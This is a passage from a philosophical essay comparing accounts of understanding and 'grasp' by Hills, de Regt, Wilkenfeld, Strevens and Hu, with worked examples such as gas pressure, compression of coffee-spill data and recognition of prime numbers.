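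Newman also thinks that some philosophers require too much for understanding. In *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, Newman (2012) imagines someone who follows a standard explanation of how airplanes stay up. Air moves faster over the wing than under it, faster air exerts less pressure, and so the greater pressure below holds the plane up. This person can see how the conclusion follows when somebody else derives it, but he is poor at derivations and can't use the theory to solve any further problem. Newman insists that he still understands why the plane stays up. Newman was objecting to Henk de Regt, but Hills's requirements about similar cases seem open to the same objection.

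In the later paper, Newman compares three kinds of people who have heard this explanation:

- His four-year-old daughter knows what the words mean, can memorize the sentences and believes them because she trusts him. When he asks her how a hang-glider stays up, she has no answer.
- His philosophy students have forgotten most of the physics they once learned, but they are tacitly aware that pressure is a force and that forces can lift things. They can't say what would happen if the wings had twice the area.
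- A few students with more physics can work that out. (At the same speed, the lift would roughly double.)

Newman credits the philosophy students with understanding and thinks that requiring the physics students' skills would be too demanding. He also says that the philosophy students can see that a hang-glider works by the same principle. They pick out the properties that produce the lift and recognize them in another example. This is very close to explaining a similar but not identical case, so the philosophy students may well meet Hills's requirements. Newman and Hills would disagree about them only if the similar cases had to include the case of doubling the wings.

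Hills doesn't specify how similar a similar case must be. If it can be nearly identical, the requirement is too easy, because Nadia's nephew could probably predict that pizza dough made with boiling water won't rise. But the requirement is too hard if the case can be very different. For example, some laundry detergents contain enzymes, which aren't alive but also stop working if the water is too hot. A good baker might never connect this with bread, and we wouldn't conclude that she doesn't understand why the loaf stayed flat.

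It makes sense to treat grasp as a matter of degree, so that a person understands an explanation better the further she can extend it. This fits the fact that some people understand better than others, but it gives up any sharp line between those who understand and those who don't.

It also leaves unclear how to measure the distance. The cake looks more like the loaf than the yogurt does, but only the yogurt's failure had the same kind of cause as the loaf's. The relevant similarity is in whatever explains the outcome, so whoever chooses the test cases must already know what that is.

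### Understanding without the words for it

Peter Lipton thought that a person could understand why something happens without being able to explain it. His example, which Khalifa examines at length in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, involves an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it drifts westward for some weeks, in what is called retrograde motion. This happens because the line of sight from the earth to Mars swings backward as the earth, on its faster inner orbit, overtakes Mars.

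Someone who works an orrery can see retrograde motion happen. Lipton says that people who learn about it this way may not be able to formulate an explanation, "Yet their understanding is real". He says much the same about a scientist who becomes expert at using a complicated machine and picks up causal information that she can't articulate.

The person at the orrery could have nearly every ability on Hills's list. She could predict that Jupiter will sometimes turn back too. She could work out that when Mars seems to move backward as seen from the earth, the earth seems to move backward as seen from Mars, because both observers are looking along the same line. But she can't explain any of it in her own words. If she understands why Mars turns back, Hills seems to ask too much.

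Hills can reply by distinguishing implicit from explicit understanding. People with implicit understanding draw the right conclusions from the reasons but can't state those reasons, whereas people with explicit understanding can do both. The person at the orrery has implicit understanding, and the full list of six abilities describes explicit understanding.

Khalifa grants that someone can understand retrograde motion without being able to explain it, but argues that a person who could also explain it would understand it better. He imagines Belle, who can do everything with an orrery that the inarticulate Andrew can, but can also give a running commentary and knows which words refer to which causes. Khalifa draws a comparison with students who complain that their essays don't reflect how deeply they understand the subject. He says this complaint is often unconvincing.

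He is probably right about the students, since people who can't write an explanation often don't have one. But he stipulates that Andrew knows the causes and that Belle's only advantage is knowing the words for them. If that advantage gave her a better understanding of the motion of Mars, then learning to describe it in French would improve her understanding further, which seems implausible.

Khalifa's other argument, that explaining doesn't require speech, is better. A man who can't speak might explain in sign language that flipping a switch starts and stops an oscillator. Someone who flips the switch to show an audience how it works is doing something similar. Likewise, a person who turns the handle of an orrery and points at the right moment may already have explained why Mars turns back. If "in her own words" covers gestures, she may have all six abilities.

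*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* sets a stricter standard for science, where people must be able to state the underlying principles as well as have the tacit ability to predict things and interact with them. This standard is reasonable for scientists, who have to check one another's explanations, but it doesn't show that someone who can't state the principles has failed to grasp them.

If implicit understanding is real understanding-why, a person can grasp an explanation without having all six abilities. Someone who lacks only the ability to put the explanation into words can still follow it and draw the right conclusions in old and new cases. These remaining abilities are hard to distinguish from reliable inferential ability.

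Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects, conversely, that the list leaves something out. She argues that Hills can't account for the importance of first-personal experience in achieving moral understanding. For example, a man might learn why it is wrong to humiliate people only after someone has humiliated him. Hills could reply that he acquired the abilities through the experience, and that someone else might acquire them in another way. Whether this reply works depends on whether grasp involves anything more than the abilities.

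### Whether the abilities are the grasp or come from it

Hills's wording leaves open whether grasp is nothing more than a set of abilities or only involves them. She explains grasp "as a set of abilities" in 2013, but she also says that understanding "essentially involves" them, and in 2015 she says that grasping why charity is good "involves having a set of abilities". Sliwa reads her as saying that the abilities constitute moral understanding. But one thing can involve another without consisting in it, as measles involves a rash that is a symptom of the disease.

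The comparison with the ball suggests that the abilities, too, are symptoms of grasp. Holding a ball consists in having one's fingers around it, and the ability to throw it is a result. A person could also control a ball without holding it, for instance by remote control if it had a motor inside. If grasping an explanation is like this, something in the mind must play the part of the fingers. In a later paper, *Is moral understanding a kind of moral vision?*, Hills (2024) calls it promising to identify moral understanding with moral perception. If people can explain and infer because they have seen a reason, then seeing the reason might be the grasp and the abilities its effects.

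Cases of temporary impairment don't settle the question. A baker with a high fever may be unable to explain anything about bread until the next morning, but it seems wrong to say that she stopped understanding it overnight. One could say that her grasp remained and the fever blocked its effects, or equally that she kept the abilities but a fever isn't the right circumstance for using them.

Whether grasp can exceed inferential ability nevertheless depends on the answer to this question. If the abilities constitute grasp, then anyone who has them grasps the explanation, regardless of how she acquired them or what goes on in her mind when she uses them. Grasp would then exceed reliable inference only because Hills also requires a correct judgment about the reason and, for explicit understanding, the ability to state it.

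If the abilities come from something else, two people could have the same abilities for different reasons. One electrician might answer from a mental model of the circuit and another from a memorized table. Someone could then say that only the first grasps why the house burned down, but they would have to explain what the first electrician has and why it counts as grasp. It might be the mental model itself, a body of knowledge, or, as Bourget holds in rejecting inferential theories, a conscious experience.

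But to deny that the second electrician grasps the explanation, one has to hold that the abilities must come from one particular kind of state, and "cognitive control" doesn't name one. "Grasp" might be a word for whatever gives a person cognitive control, just as "poison" is a word for whatever makes people ill in a certain way, which covers both arsenic and cyanide although they work differently. If so, the memorized table would count as grasp just as much as the mental model, since it gives the same control.

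## Grasp as skill in using theories and mental models

Hills lists what a person can do when she grasps an explanation, but not what she uses to do it. De Regt thinks scientists use a theory, and that they understand a phenomenon only if they can use it skillfully. Daniel Wilkenfeld thinks people use mental representations, most of which aren't theories. He later added that a good representation packs a lot of information into a short description.

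### Theories that scientists can use

In *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values* (2018), de Regt says that theories are intelligible if scientists have the skills to use them fruitfully. In his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, he says more fully that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and doesn't contradict itself (quoted and discussed in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book).

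De Regt defines intelligibility as the value that scientists attach to the qualities of a theory that make it easier for them to use. These can include being simple, familiar or easy to visualize. Which qualities help depends on the scientists' skills. For example, physicists in 1926 had two versions of quantum mechanics, which turned out to be mathematically equivalent. Werner Heisenberg's used matrices, which few physicists had worked with. Erwin Schrödinger's used a type of wave equation they had worked with for years, and many found it much easier.

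De Regt also offers a test, by which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of the theory without calculating exactly. That is, they can tell roughly what will happen, such as whether a quantity will go up or down.

### Predicting the pressure of a gas

According to the kinetic theory, a gas in a cylinder with a piston at one end consists of a vast number of molecules that fly about and bounce off the walls. Each bounce gives the wall a tiny push, and the pressure is the total push on each unit of area.

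Suppose someone pushes the piston in slowly, keeping the temperature the same. The molecules move as fast as before but have less distance to cover between the ends, so they hit the ends more often and the pressure rises. Now suppose she leaves the piston where it is and heats the gas. The molecules speed up, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises again.

With a little arithmetic, one can use the same picture to work out how much the pressure changes. If the piston halves the length of the cylinder, the molecules hit the ends twice as often, so the pressure there doubles. They hit the curved side as often as before, but its area is halved, so the pressure doubles there too. If the molecules move twice as fast, they hit twice as hard and twice as often, so the pressure is four times as great.

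A student who knows only the ideal gas law, *pV* = *nRT*, can also see from the equation that the pressure rises when the volume shrinks and nothing else changes. So he passes de Regt's test for the gas law, even if he has never heard of molecules. But he can't use the equation to work out what would happen if the molecules attracted one another. Someone who pictures the molecules can see that the others would hold back a molecule as it neared the wall, so it would hit less hard and the pressure would be a little lower. De Regt's test therefore measures skill with a particular theory, which may not be a deep one.

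### The feeling of understanding

Carl Hempel, who dominated the philosophy of explanation in the mid-twentieth century, would have been suspicious of all this. He thought of an explanation as an argument from laws and particular facts to the phenomenon being explained. Because the sense of understanding an argument gives depends on who is reading it, unlike the argument's soundness, Hempel considered understanding subjective and psychological, and concluded that a theory of explanation should leave it out.

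The philosopher J. D. Trout pointed out that scientists throughout history have felt they understood something when their explanation was wrong, as *Understanding Physics* (2021) recounts. The feeling is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

De Regt accepts that the feeling of understanding is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding. The man with the unplugged refrigerator has the feeling without the understanding, since everything makes sense to him and he is wrong. A physicist who has explained gas pressure to students for thirty years may feel nothing click when she explains it again, but she still understands it.

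De Regt (2009), in *The Epistemic Value of Understanding*, denies that understanding is only a feeling. He argues against Hempel and Trout that the pragmatic side of explanation, the side that concerns its users, is crucial to the aims of science. Building an argument from laws and facts takes skill, because a scientist has to pick the relevant laws, decide what to ignore and see how the pieces fit together. If so, even Hempel's objective arguments depend on the understanding he wanted to leave out.

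This is a good reply to the charge of subjectivity. Whether a piece of piano music is playable depends on the pianist but not on how she feels about it, and an audience can hear whether she can play it. Similarly, other people can check whether a physicist correctly predicted what the gas would do.

Trout complained that de Regt had misread him, because he had distinguished genuine understanding from counterfeit understanding and had never dismissed the genuine kind. They still disagree about what makes understanding genuine: for Trout it depends on having a correct explanation, and for de Regt on being able to use a theory. (Newman, who developed his own inferential model, placed the two at opposite ends of a spectrum.)

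Experience may still help, even if we reject the feeling of satisfaction. *Phenomenological understanding and electric eels* (2017) describes a kind of understanding that is neither theoretical nor a feeling of satisfaction, and argues that it helped researchers discover how electric eels numb people.

### Changing a representation in the mind

Most people who understand a friend or a painting have no theory of it. Wilkenfeld wanted an account that would cover these cases too, and in 2013 he proposed that understanding is representation manipulability. Wilkenfeld (2015), in *MUDdy understanding*, repeats the official definition. It concerns statements that a thinker understands some object, which somebody makes in a certain context. Such a statement is true if and only if:

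- the thinker has a mental representation of the object;
- in the hypothetical situations that matter in that context, she could make small changes to this representation and so produce a different representation of the same object; and
- having the new representation would enable her to draw inferences about the object, or to manipulate it, in ways that are effective by the standards of that context.

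For example, Rosa has a mental map of her town. When a flood closes the bridge, she removes the bridge from it and works out another way to the hospital. Her neighbor has memorized a list of turns that gets him to the hospital just as quickly on a normal day. His list is also a representation, but he couldn't get there today by making a small change to it.

The "object" in the definition can be almost anything, including an event, a person, a proof or a state of affairs, such as the coffee's having spilled. Wilkenfeld sets languages aside as a possible special case. The definition can be this general because it doesn't specify what people must be able to do with their representations. The context settles that by determining which hypothetical situations matter and what counts as effective. Depending on what we are looking for, understanding why two people became friends might require being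 able to give a talk about it at a psychology conference, or being able to help a newcomer get through a party with them.

The context that counts is that of the person who says the thinker understands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* discusses a student who understands some history by the standards of an introductory class but not in a room with a panel of experts. The philosopher J. Adam Carter objects that the student is better described as understanding it in both places, but only to a low degree by the experts' standards. As with the pupil and the climate scientist, comparing how much people understand is more informative than saying only whether they understand.

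### Termites and a being that knows everything

If understanding requires being able to manipulate a representation, it should be possible to know a great deal and still not understand. Wilkenfeld and Hellmann give an example with simulated termites. Each termite walks at random until it comes to a wood chip. If it is carrying a chip, it drops it there, and if it isn't, it picks one up. Then it starts again. Eventually the termites clear the landscape of scattered chips. Wilkenfeld and Hellmann claim that a person can know both the rules and the result and still not see how the rules produce it until she runs a simulation.

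The result is hard to see from the rules. But a termite puts down a chip only where there already is one, so it can carry off the last chip of a small pile but can't start a new pile in an empty place. Small piles therefore tend to disappear. A person who is told this sees much better how the landscape gets cleared, without running the model. This favors Khalifa, who, as Wilkenfeld reports, thinks that manipulating a model merely gives scientists more explanatory information.

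Christoph Kelp objects to the whole approach by imagining a being that knows everything but draws no inferences, makes no predictions and manipulates no representations. Kelp thinks that such a being would understand everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Wilkenfeld's behalf that this assumes what is in dispute, that knowing enough facts is sufficient for understanding. The example also doesn't clearly count against Wilkenfeld, because he requires only that the being *could* change its representations, and a being can have an ability that it never uses. Kelp needs a being that couldn't change them, and it is harder to be confident that such a being would understand everything.

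### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld later found a problem with his definition. Someone who has memorized a long proof could correct any mistake in it by reciting the text from memory until she gets past the mistake. She can therefore change her representation of the proof in a useful way, but she doesn't seem to understand it.

Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, therefore proposes a different account. He says that some of his logic students, just after cramming for an exam, could recite a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that he couldn't. He doesn't need to recite it, because he can rebuild it from some basic facts, rules and strategies that he knows. When he was in graduate school, another student memorized an entire proof to save time in an exam. Wilkenfeld says that student would have been lost if he had forgotten one step in the middle.

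On the new account, understanding *is* having a small core of information and being able to rebuild the rest from it. One person understands an object better than another in a given context to the extent that she can use an accurate and shorter description to generate more information about it of a kind useful in that context. She must also have some sense of which information is relevant.

To say what "shorter" means, Wilkenfeld borrows the idea of minimum description length from statistics. The length of a description has two parts:

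total length = length of the rule + length of the data, given the rule

The second part covers whatever the rule doesn't determine. If a string alternates perfectly between 0 and 1, the rule and the first digit determine the whole string. Most real data have exceptions, and recording them takes up space.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a coffee shop has a list of 1,000 times someone knocked a cup of coffee, with the force of each knock and how full the cup was. We want to add whether the coffee spilled. Each "yes" or "no" takes one bit, so storing the outcomes individually takes 1,000 bits. Alternatively, we can store a rule and a list of the knocks for which it gives the wrong answer. Identifying each exception takes 10 bits, because 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 things. We also need 10 bits to record how many exceptions there are.

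| What we store | Rule (bits) | Number of exceptions | Exceptions (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome singly | none | none | none | 1,000 |
| Leila's rule, which mentions only force | 25 | 60 | 10 + 600 | 635 |
| Maria's rule, which mentions force and fill level | 40 | 10 | 10 + 100 | 150 |
| A very elaborate rule | 400 | 0 | 10 | 410 |

Maria's rule is longer than Leila's, but it removes 50 exceptions, which more than makes up for the extra length. The elaborate rule has no exceptions but is still worse than Maria's. It might include a clause for a knock on a Tuesday when somebody had left a lid on the cup. Statisticians call it overfitting when a rule treats accidents in the data as part of the pattern. A rule that overfits will usually do worse on the next 1,000 knocks, and Wilkenfeld thinks avoiding overfitting is the main benefit of compression.

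### What compression adds to usefulness

One commentator suggested to Wilkenfeld that usefulness alone explained his examples. The table is part of a reply. Its four methods give the same 1,000 outcomes, so they are equally useful for answering questions about those knocks, but we wouldn't say that four people who used them understood the spills equally well. Wilkenfeld argues that understanding is generative, meaning that it lets people go from what they have to new cases. If so, he says, it matters how much new information people get out compared with how much they had to put in.

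However, we could also count answers about future knocks as useful. Maria's rule would then be more useful than the list, which has no such answers, and probably more useful than the elaborate rule. Compression would explain why her rule is so useful without being a separate requirement. It would be a separate requirement only if two people did equally well in new cases but one needed a longer description to do so. Wilkenfeld would say that this person understands less well. That is plausible if she needs twenty special rules where the other needs one, but a few extra bits hardly seem to matter.

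Wilkenfeld's view also has an odd result, which he concedes in a footnote about 22 data points that roughly follow a simple curve. A far more complicated curve might encode those points in less space than the simple curve plus each point's deviation from it. If we want to understand only those points, the complicated curve gives more understanding. The simple curve is better only because we usually want to understand how the points fit into the rest of the world.

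The account can handle simple cases of understanding-why. When Wilkenfeld tells his six-year-old daughter that he is late because a meeting ran long, she can't work out anything further from the explanation. His claim is comparative, so he can say that she still understands a little, and that his wife understands better because she has sat through such meetings and can work out much more from the same sentence.

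Understanding also involves seeing how things fit together, so a list of rules may not be the best model of the compressed information. *Compressing Graphs* proposes that people who understand something have in mind something like a graph, which they can compress. This would bring Wilkenfeld's view closer to Grimm's causal maps.

### Whose skills count

If intelligibility depends on skills, a theory can be intelligible to one group of scientists but not to another with different skills. De Regt and Dieks (2003) accept this in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* and add that a theory's intelligibility can change over time. Many of Newton's contemporaries, such as Christiaan Huygens, couldn't accept that gravity acts across empty space. Later physicists grew up with the theory and used it without trouble, though its equations were no more true than before.

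This relativity is harmless. A more serious worry is that a community might become skilled with a bad theory. De Regt excludes intelligent design, on the ground that nobody can use its principles to construct specific explanations that fit the observations. But he accepts psychology and sociology, although their principles are only loosely defined, and a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that these are much better than the principles of intelligent design. The reviewer adds that a just-so story, an explanation made up to fit the facts, can be consistent and easy to use.

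De Regt's view of flagpoles raises a similar problem. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a ten-meter flagpole casts a ten-meter shadow. We can work out either length from the other just as easily, yet most philosophers think that only the pole explains the shadow. De Regt replies that in some contexts the shadow does explain the pole. Otherwise he would have to require more than skill in drawing conclusions, because that skill works equally well in both directions. Grimm has an easier answer, which is that changing the height of the pole would change the shadow, but changing the shadow by waiting until evening does nothing to the pole.

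### Useful models that are false

De Regt (2015) says that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility rather than truth, because he wants to allow for the idealizations that scientists rely on. Economists, for example, often assume that people are perfectly rational. Nobody believes this, but it would be strange to conclude that economists understand nothing about markets.

Wilkenfeld thinks this goes too far. He says that when Copernicus first proposed that the earth goes around the sun, astronomers who followed Ptolemy and put the earth at the center could still make more accurate predictions, and were well practiced with Ptolemy's theory. So de Regt would seemingly have to say that they understood better than Copernicus why Mars sometimes appears to move backward. De Regt and his co-author Victor Gijsbers accept this conclusion.

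Wilkenfeld then imagines people who predict the future from the livers of dead animals. They have an elaborate theory, are skilled at using it and, by luck, are always right. De Regt and Gijsbers reply that the theory wouldn't be useful, because anyone who tried to change the world by following it would fail. Wilkenfeld answers that they might succeed at that by luck too. We can imagine somebody having whatever kind of success one requires by accident.

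He concludes that understanding can be good in at least two ways, accuracy and intelligibility, and that neither can replace the other. He applies this to his own 2013 definition, under which a sufficiently ingenious Ptolemaic astronomer would also have counted as understanding. Hubert and Malfatti, in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, likewise require both accuracy and intelligibility for the best possible understanding. Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, argues instead that people can understand a subject without representing it accurately, as long as they can manipulate their representation to serve the interests that matter in the context.

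The Ptolemaic astronomer, like Le Bihan's experts on rival quantum theories, may have an excellent grasp of a false explanation. His case is therefore a problem for the claim that understanding why Mars turns back is just skill, but not for the claim that grasp is just skill.

### Calculating everything

De Regt's test is about what people can see without calculating exactly, but a fast enough computer could calculate everything. It could simulate each of the billions of molecules in a cylinder and add up their collisions with the walls. It would give the right pressure for any volume and temperature without using a shortcut such as "less room, so more collisions".

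Lacking the shortcut doesn't violate any requirement of de Regt's, because he presents the test as a sufficient condition and leaves room for theories to be intelligible in other ways. But this leaves it unclear what the shortcut contributes to grasp. Physicists need it because they can't calculate everything. They use it to decide which calculations are worth doing and to spot likely errors, such as a program's output showing that squeezing a gas has lowered its pressure. A machine that never made mistakes and never ran out of time would have little use for it. Qualitative insight might be part of grasp, or it might only be a way for people to use a theory despite calculating slowly.

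De Regt's definition doesn't decide between these, since it defines intelligibility by what scientists value in a theory, and the computer doesn't value anything. Wilkenfeld says that scientists who depend on computers understand because they know what kind of result to expect, know how to use the computer to get a precise one, and can remember the results afterwards. Someone who knew only which button to press would understand very little. This seems right about the people, but it leaves open whether a program that contains the whole theory and can apply it to any gas is more like the scientist or the button.

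### Short descriptions that are hard to unpack

The description with the fewest basic parts is not always the clearest. Logicians can replace "and", "or", "not" and "if" with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, where *p* | *q* means that *p* and *q* aren't both true. "Not *p*" becomes *p* | *p*, and "*p* and *q*" becomes (*p* | *q*) | (*p* | *q*). A system with only this symbol has fewer basic parts than the usual ones, but most people find it much harder to follow. Paul Humphreys used such systems to argue against the view that we understand more whenever we reduce the number of basic principles.

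Wilkenfeld replies that a Sheffer-stroke system doesn't compress anything for most of us. We can't rebuild proofs from it, so we have to learn them by rote, as did the student in the exam, who was working in such a system. On his view, understanding depends on how much a person can actually generate from her description. He admits that this ties understanding closely to the way human minds work, but he doesn't mind, because he takes understanding to be a state of persons.

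The reply works, but it means that length in bits can't measure understanding by itself. The formula for total length includes the space a description takes up but not the effort of unpacking it. Two people could memorize the same short set of axioms, and one might derive a theorem in a minute while the other failed to derive it in a week. They differ in their skill with the axioms, which is what de Regt had in mind when he called a theory intelligible to some scientists and not to others.

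## Grasp as the ability to recognize what an explanation is about

Hills, de Regt and Wilkenfeld count many skills toward understanding, including explaining, predicting and rebuilding a proof. Strevens thinks grasp depends on only one skill, recognition. On his account, a person grasps a property that an explanation mentions, such as being a prime number, to the extent that she can recognize the things that have it.

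Strevens starts with two students. The physics student has learned by drill to draw the slope's push on a sliding block. A biology student has memorized several formulas for effective population without paying much attention to what effective population is. It is an adjusted number that biologists use in place of the real population when a model's simplifying assumptions, such as random mating, would distort the results. The right formula depends on how the animals live.

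The student can calculate effective population size with two standard formulas. One is for uneven numbers of males and females. In a herd with 10 males and 90 females, every calf has one of only 10 fathers, so chance has more influence on which genes survive. The formula gives an effective population of 4 × 10 × 90 / (10 + 90) = 36. The other formula is for populations that rise and fall, and it gives 25 for a population that goes from 100 to 10 and back to 100. She can use these results to say how fast a version of a gene is likely to die out. But she can't say why she puts 36 into the model when there are 100 animals, and she is stuck if none of her formulas fits.

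According to Strevens, both students believe the correct explanation and know it, since they learned it from competent teachers. He concludes that they lack something other than belief or knowledge. In his view, knowledge requires a belief to be secure, whereas grasp requires it to be "perspicuous", or clear to the person who has it. He says he has no space to defend this contrast.

The biology student is weak evidence for it, because she also doesn't know why the model needs a smaller number. The physics student is better evidence, because Newton had no deeper explanation of the slope's push than she does, yet he grasped it.

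### Knowing a dog when you see one

A definition that the biology student could only recite wouldn't help her, and Strevens adds that some scientific terms, such as "species", may not have definitions. People can also understand explanations without definitions. Most entomologists understand explanations about insects very well and have no interest in how philosophers define an insect. A dog owner can recognize dogs and understand why they have such a keen sense of smell without any theory of what makes an animal a dog.

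Recognition, in Strevens's sense, is any inference to the conclusion that "this is one of those", so it doesn't have to involve the senses. A person can recognize that 41 is prime, or that there is a black hole at the center of the galaxy. How well she grasps a property depends on her accuracy and her scope. Accuracy is how reliably she distinguishes things that have the property from things that don't, and scope is how wide a variety of things that have it she can recognize. She must also recognize them without help from other people. Someone who identifies trilobites by reading the museum's labels doesn't thereby grasp what a trilobite is.

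The physics student's scope is tiny because she can find the push only in a few drilled cases. Once the idea "clicks", she can draw the arrow in any number of new cases. Strevens holds that whatever gives her this ability also gives her a grasp of the idea.

When Strevens judges whether people grasp something, he counts what they could recognize in principle. Few gallery visitors can spot a forged painting, but he says they grasp what a forgery is, because they would recognize one if they watched the forger paint it. He gives a similar reason why most people have a better grasp of what a planet around another star is than of what dark energy is. They will never travel to such a planet, but they would recognize it if they did.

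In the forgery example, the visitors' ability to recognize the forger's work seems more like a result of their grasp than the grasp itself. They would recognize the work for what it was because they already know what makes something a forgery.

### Detection without use

Unlike Hills, Strevens holds that grasping a property is only a matter of being able to detect it, and that what a person can do with the property once she has found it adds nothing to her grasp.

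Strevens supports this with the example of a child who is good at arithmetic and has just learned the definition of a prime number. She can test whether a number is prime but can do almost nothing else with the idea. She may not know that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, and she couldn't prove anything about primes. Strevens says she still has a firm grasp of what a prime is, because she knows exactly what she is thinking about. He thinks the rest of what there is to understand about primes goes beyond grasp.

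Still, the child can use the idea a little. If someone tells her that 41 is prime, she can work out that 41 chairs won't make several equal rows of two or more chairs. The definition lets her draw conclusions from the fact that a number is prime, as well as find out that it is prime.

Brandom's parrot, which squawks at red things, comes closer to detection without use. *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* compares it to a thermostat and to iron that rusts only in some surroundings, since none of them has a concept of what it responds to. Strevens could reply that the parrot can't think about redness at all, and that he is describing the grasp of beings that can. But if Brandom is right that having a concept requires being able to make inferences, a being that can think about redness can already draw some conclusions from the fact that something is red, so it can't have detection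 alone.

Strevens accepts that in science, detection and use usually go together. A physicist can't see electric charge, so she infers that a glass rod is charged from the fact that someone has rubbed it with silk, or from the sparks it gives off. The theory she relies on for this inference also lets her make predictions about the rod.

### Scanners, chicken sexers and thrimes

After the Second World War, physicists had far more photographs of particle collisions than they could inspect, so they hired "scanners" to look through them. Most scanners had no background in physics. A talented scanner could pick out protons very reliably with little idea of what a proton was, so the recognition account seems to credit her with a grasp she lacked.

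Strevens replies that the scanner didn't recognize protons without help, because she had no idea how to make the photographs. It doesn't matter that somebody had to teach her what to look for, since parents also teach their children what dogs look like. But a child can then go out and find dogs alone, while the scanner needed physicists to supply every new picture. Strevens accepts that, by this standard, there may be some properties that no individual scientist grasps firmly, because it takes instrument-builders, theorists and analysts together to detect them. (It is also unclear what recognition without help would be for a system that has learned about the world only from text.)

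This reply doesn't cover every case. Strevens invents the word "thrime" for a prime number between 15 and 30. Suppose a beginner hears only that "thrime" refers to some mathematical property and that the numbers with this property are 17, 19, 23 and 29. She will classify every number correctly without further help, yet she has almost no idea what a thrime is. For all she knows, it is an odd number between 16 and 30 that isn't divisible by 3 or 5, which gives the same four numbers.

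Chicken sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into males and females, are a real example of expert recognition. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, report that experts can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 percent accuracy, looking at each for less than half a second. The experts say they often have no idea how they decide, according to Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*. But the skill can be partly explained, since novices in the 1987 study improved significantly after detailed instructions about what to look for, as The Last Word on Nothing reports in *Thank God It’s Sexy Friday*.

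Strevens thinks that chicken sexers grasp what a male chick is because they have ordinary concepts of maleness and of chickens, and that their special skill adds little or nothing. His point doesn't depend on the skill being mysterious. A novice who reads which shape to look for gains a new way to identify males but learns nothing more about what it is to be male.

In each of these cases, what lets the person think about the property has almost nothing to do with what lets her recognize it. Strevens therefore revises the account. In the final version, a person grasps a property to the extent that the knowledge and abilities that let her think about it also let her recognize it without help.

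| Person and property | What lets her think about it | What lets her recognize it | Her grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, thrimes | The word "thrime" | A list of four numbers | Minimal |
| Scanner, protons | The word "proton" | A pattern in a photograph | Minimal |
| Chicken sexer, male chicks | Ordinary concepts of maleness and chickens | Small physical differences | Solid, but not because of her skill |
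| Child, primes | The definition | The definition | Firm |
| Dog owner, dogs | Familiarity with dogs | Familiarity with dogs | Reasonable |

The last row is open to doubt because the dog owner also has the word "dog". If the word alone enables her to think about dogs, she is like the beginner, except that she has a better way of recognizing them. Strevens has to say that her familiarity with dogs plays a substantial part in making her thoughts be about dogs. That is plausible, but philosophers disagree about what makes a thought be about one thing rather than another.

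The revision bears on whether grasp is more than reliable inference. In the first version, the biology student could improve her grasp just by memorizing more formulas. In the final version, more formulas help only if they also contribute to her ability to think about effective population. Strevens can therefore say, without mentioning conscious experience, that two people who classify things equally reliably differ in grasp because their abilities have different sources.

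### What-if questions about a proposition

Hu's *Grasping a proposition* defends a counterfactual account of grasp against the recognition and phenomenal accounts. On this account, a person grasps a proposition if and only if she mentally processes it in a way that enables her to answer relevant what-if questions about it. Hu takes grasp to explain this ability rather than to be the ability itself.

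Hu mainly argues against the phenomenal account, which Bourget (2015) defends in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*. The argument uses the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, who knows all the physical facts about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Hu gives her a child who lives there too and has only her word that ripe tomatoes are red. Although neither has ever seen red, Mary can say whether a tomato would look red under a green light or without lycopene, its red pigment, and the child can't. Hu concludes that Mary grasps the proposition that ripe tomatoes are red better than the child does. When Mary leaves the room and sees a tomato, her grasp improves further, because she can now say how seeing a red tomato differs from seeing a gray picture of one.

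In *Why Mary Left Her Room*, McSweeney defends another phenomenal view, that people grasp something by matching what they experience with what they think. Hu objects that Mary might match a red tomato with the right thought by a lucky guess, or because a companion told her to, and that neither would improve her grasp. Hu says that if she can match them reliably and on her own, she can already reason about what-ifs.

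Hu's objection to Strevens concerns the proposition that 95,369 is a prime number greater than 10,000. Someone might know the definition of a prime but be unable to tell without help whether any number that large is prime. He can still say that adding 831 would give 96,200, which isn't prime, and that if 95,369 is prime, it can't be the product of 95 and 369. Hu says that he has some grasp of the proposition, while the recognition account implies that he has none.

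But anyone who can do long division can find out whether 95,369 is prime. If it weren't, it would be divisible by at least one of the 63 primes up to 308, and a patient person could try them all in an afternoon. Strevens counts what people can do in principle, however slowly, so he can agree with Hu that this person has some grasp.

Some of Hu's what-if questions are also too easy. One asks whether the proposition would still be true if a drug made everyone believe that 95,369 wasn't prime. Someone who had never heard of primes could answer that correctly. Hu admits that deciding which questions are relevant is complex, and relies on clear intuitions instead of a theory.

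Hu's distinction between propositions and facts is more helpful. People can grasp a proposition without having decided whether it is true. But Hu agrees that grasping a *fact* plausibly requires them to recognize some instances of each property involved. Understanding-why requires a correct explanation, so it involves grasping facts. Hu's objection may therefore leave Strevens's account of understanding-why largely intact.

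### From properties to whole explanations

Strevens defines recognition as a kind of inference, so his account may just describe one sort of reliable inferential ability. Dietz (2022) points out that in ordinary English, recognizing that something is so entails knowing that it is so. Strevens needs a looser sense, since he thinks that people can grasp something without knowing it. For example, chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, used this false theory to reliably detect oxygen, which they called "dephlogisticated air". Strevens counts that as recognition. In the first version of his account, then, grasping a property is just being able to classify things reliably.

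An explanation also has a structure that relates its properties to one another. Strevens suggests that a person grasps a causal structure if she can recognize it in the world, but he leaves the details for later work.

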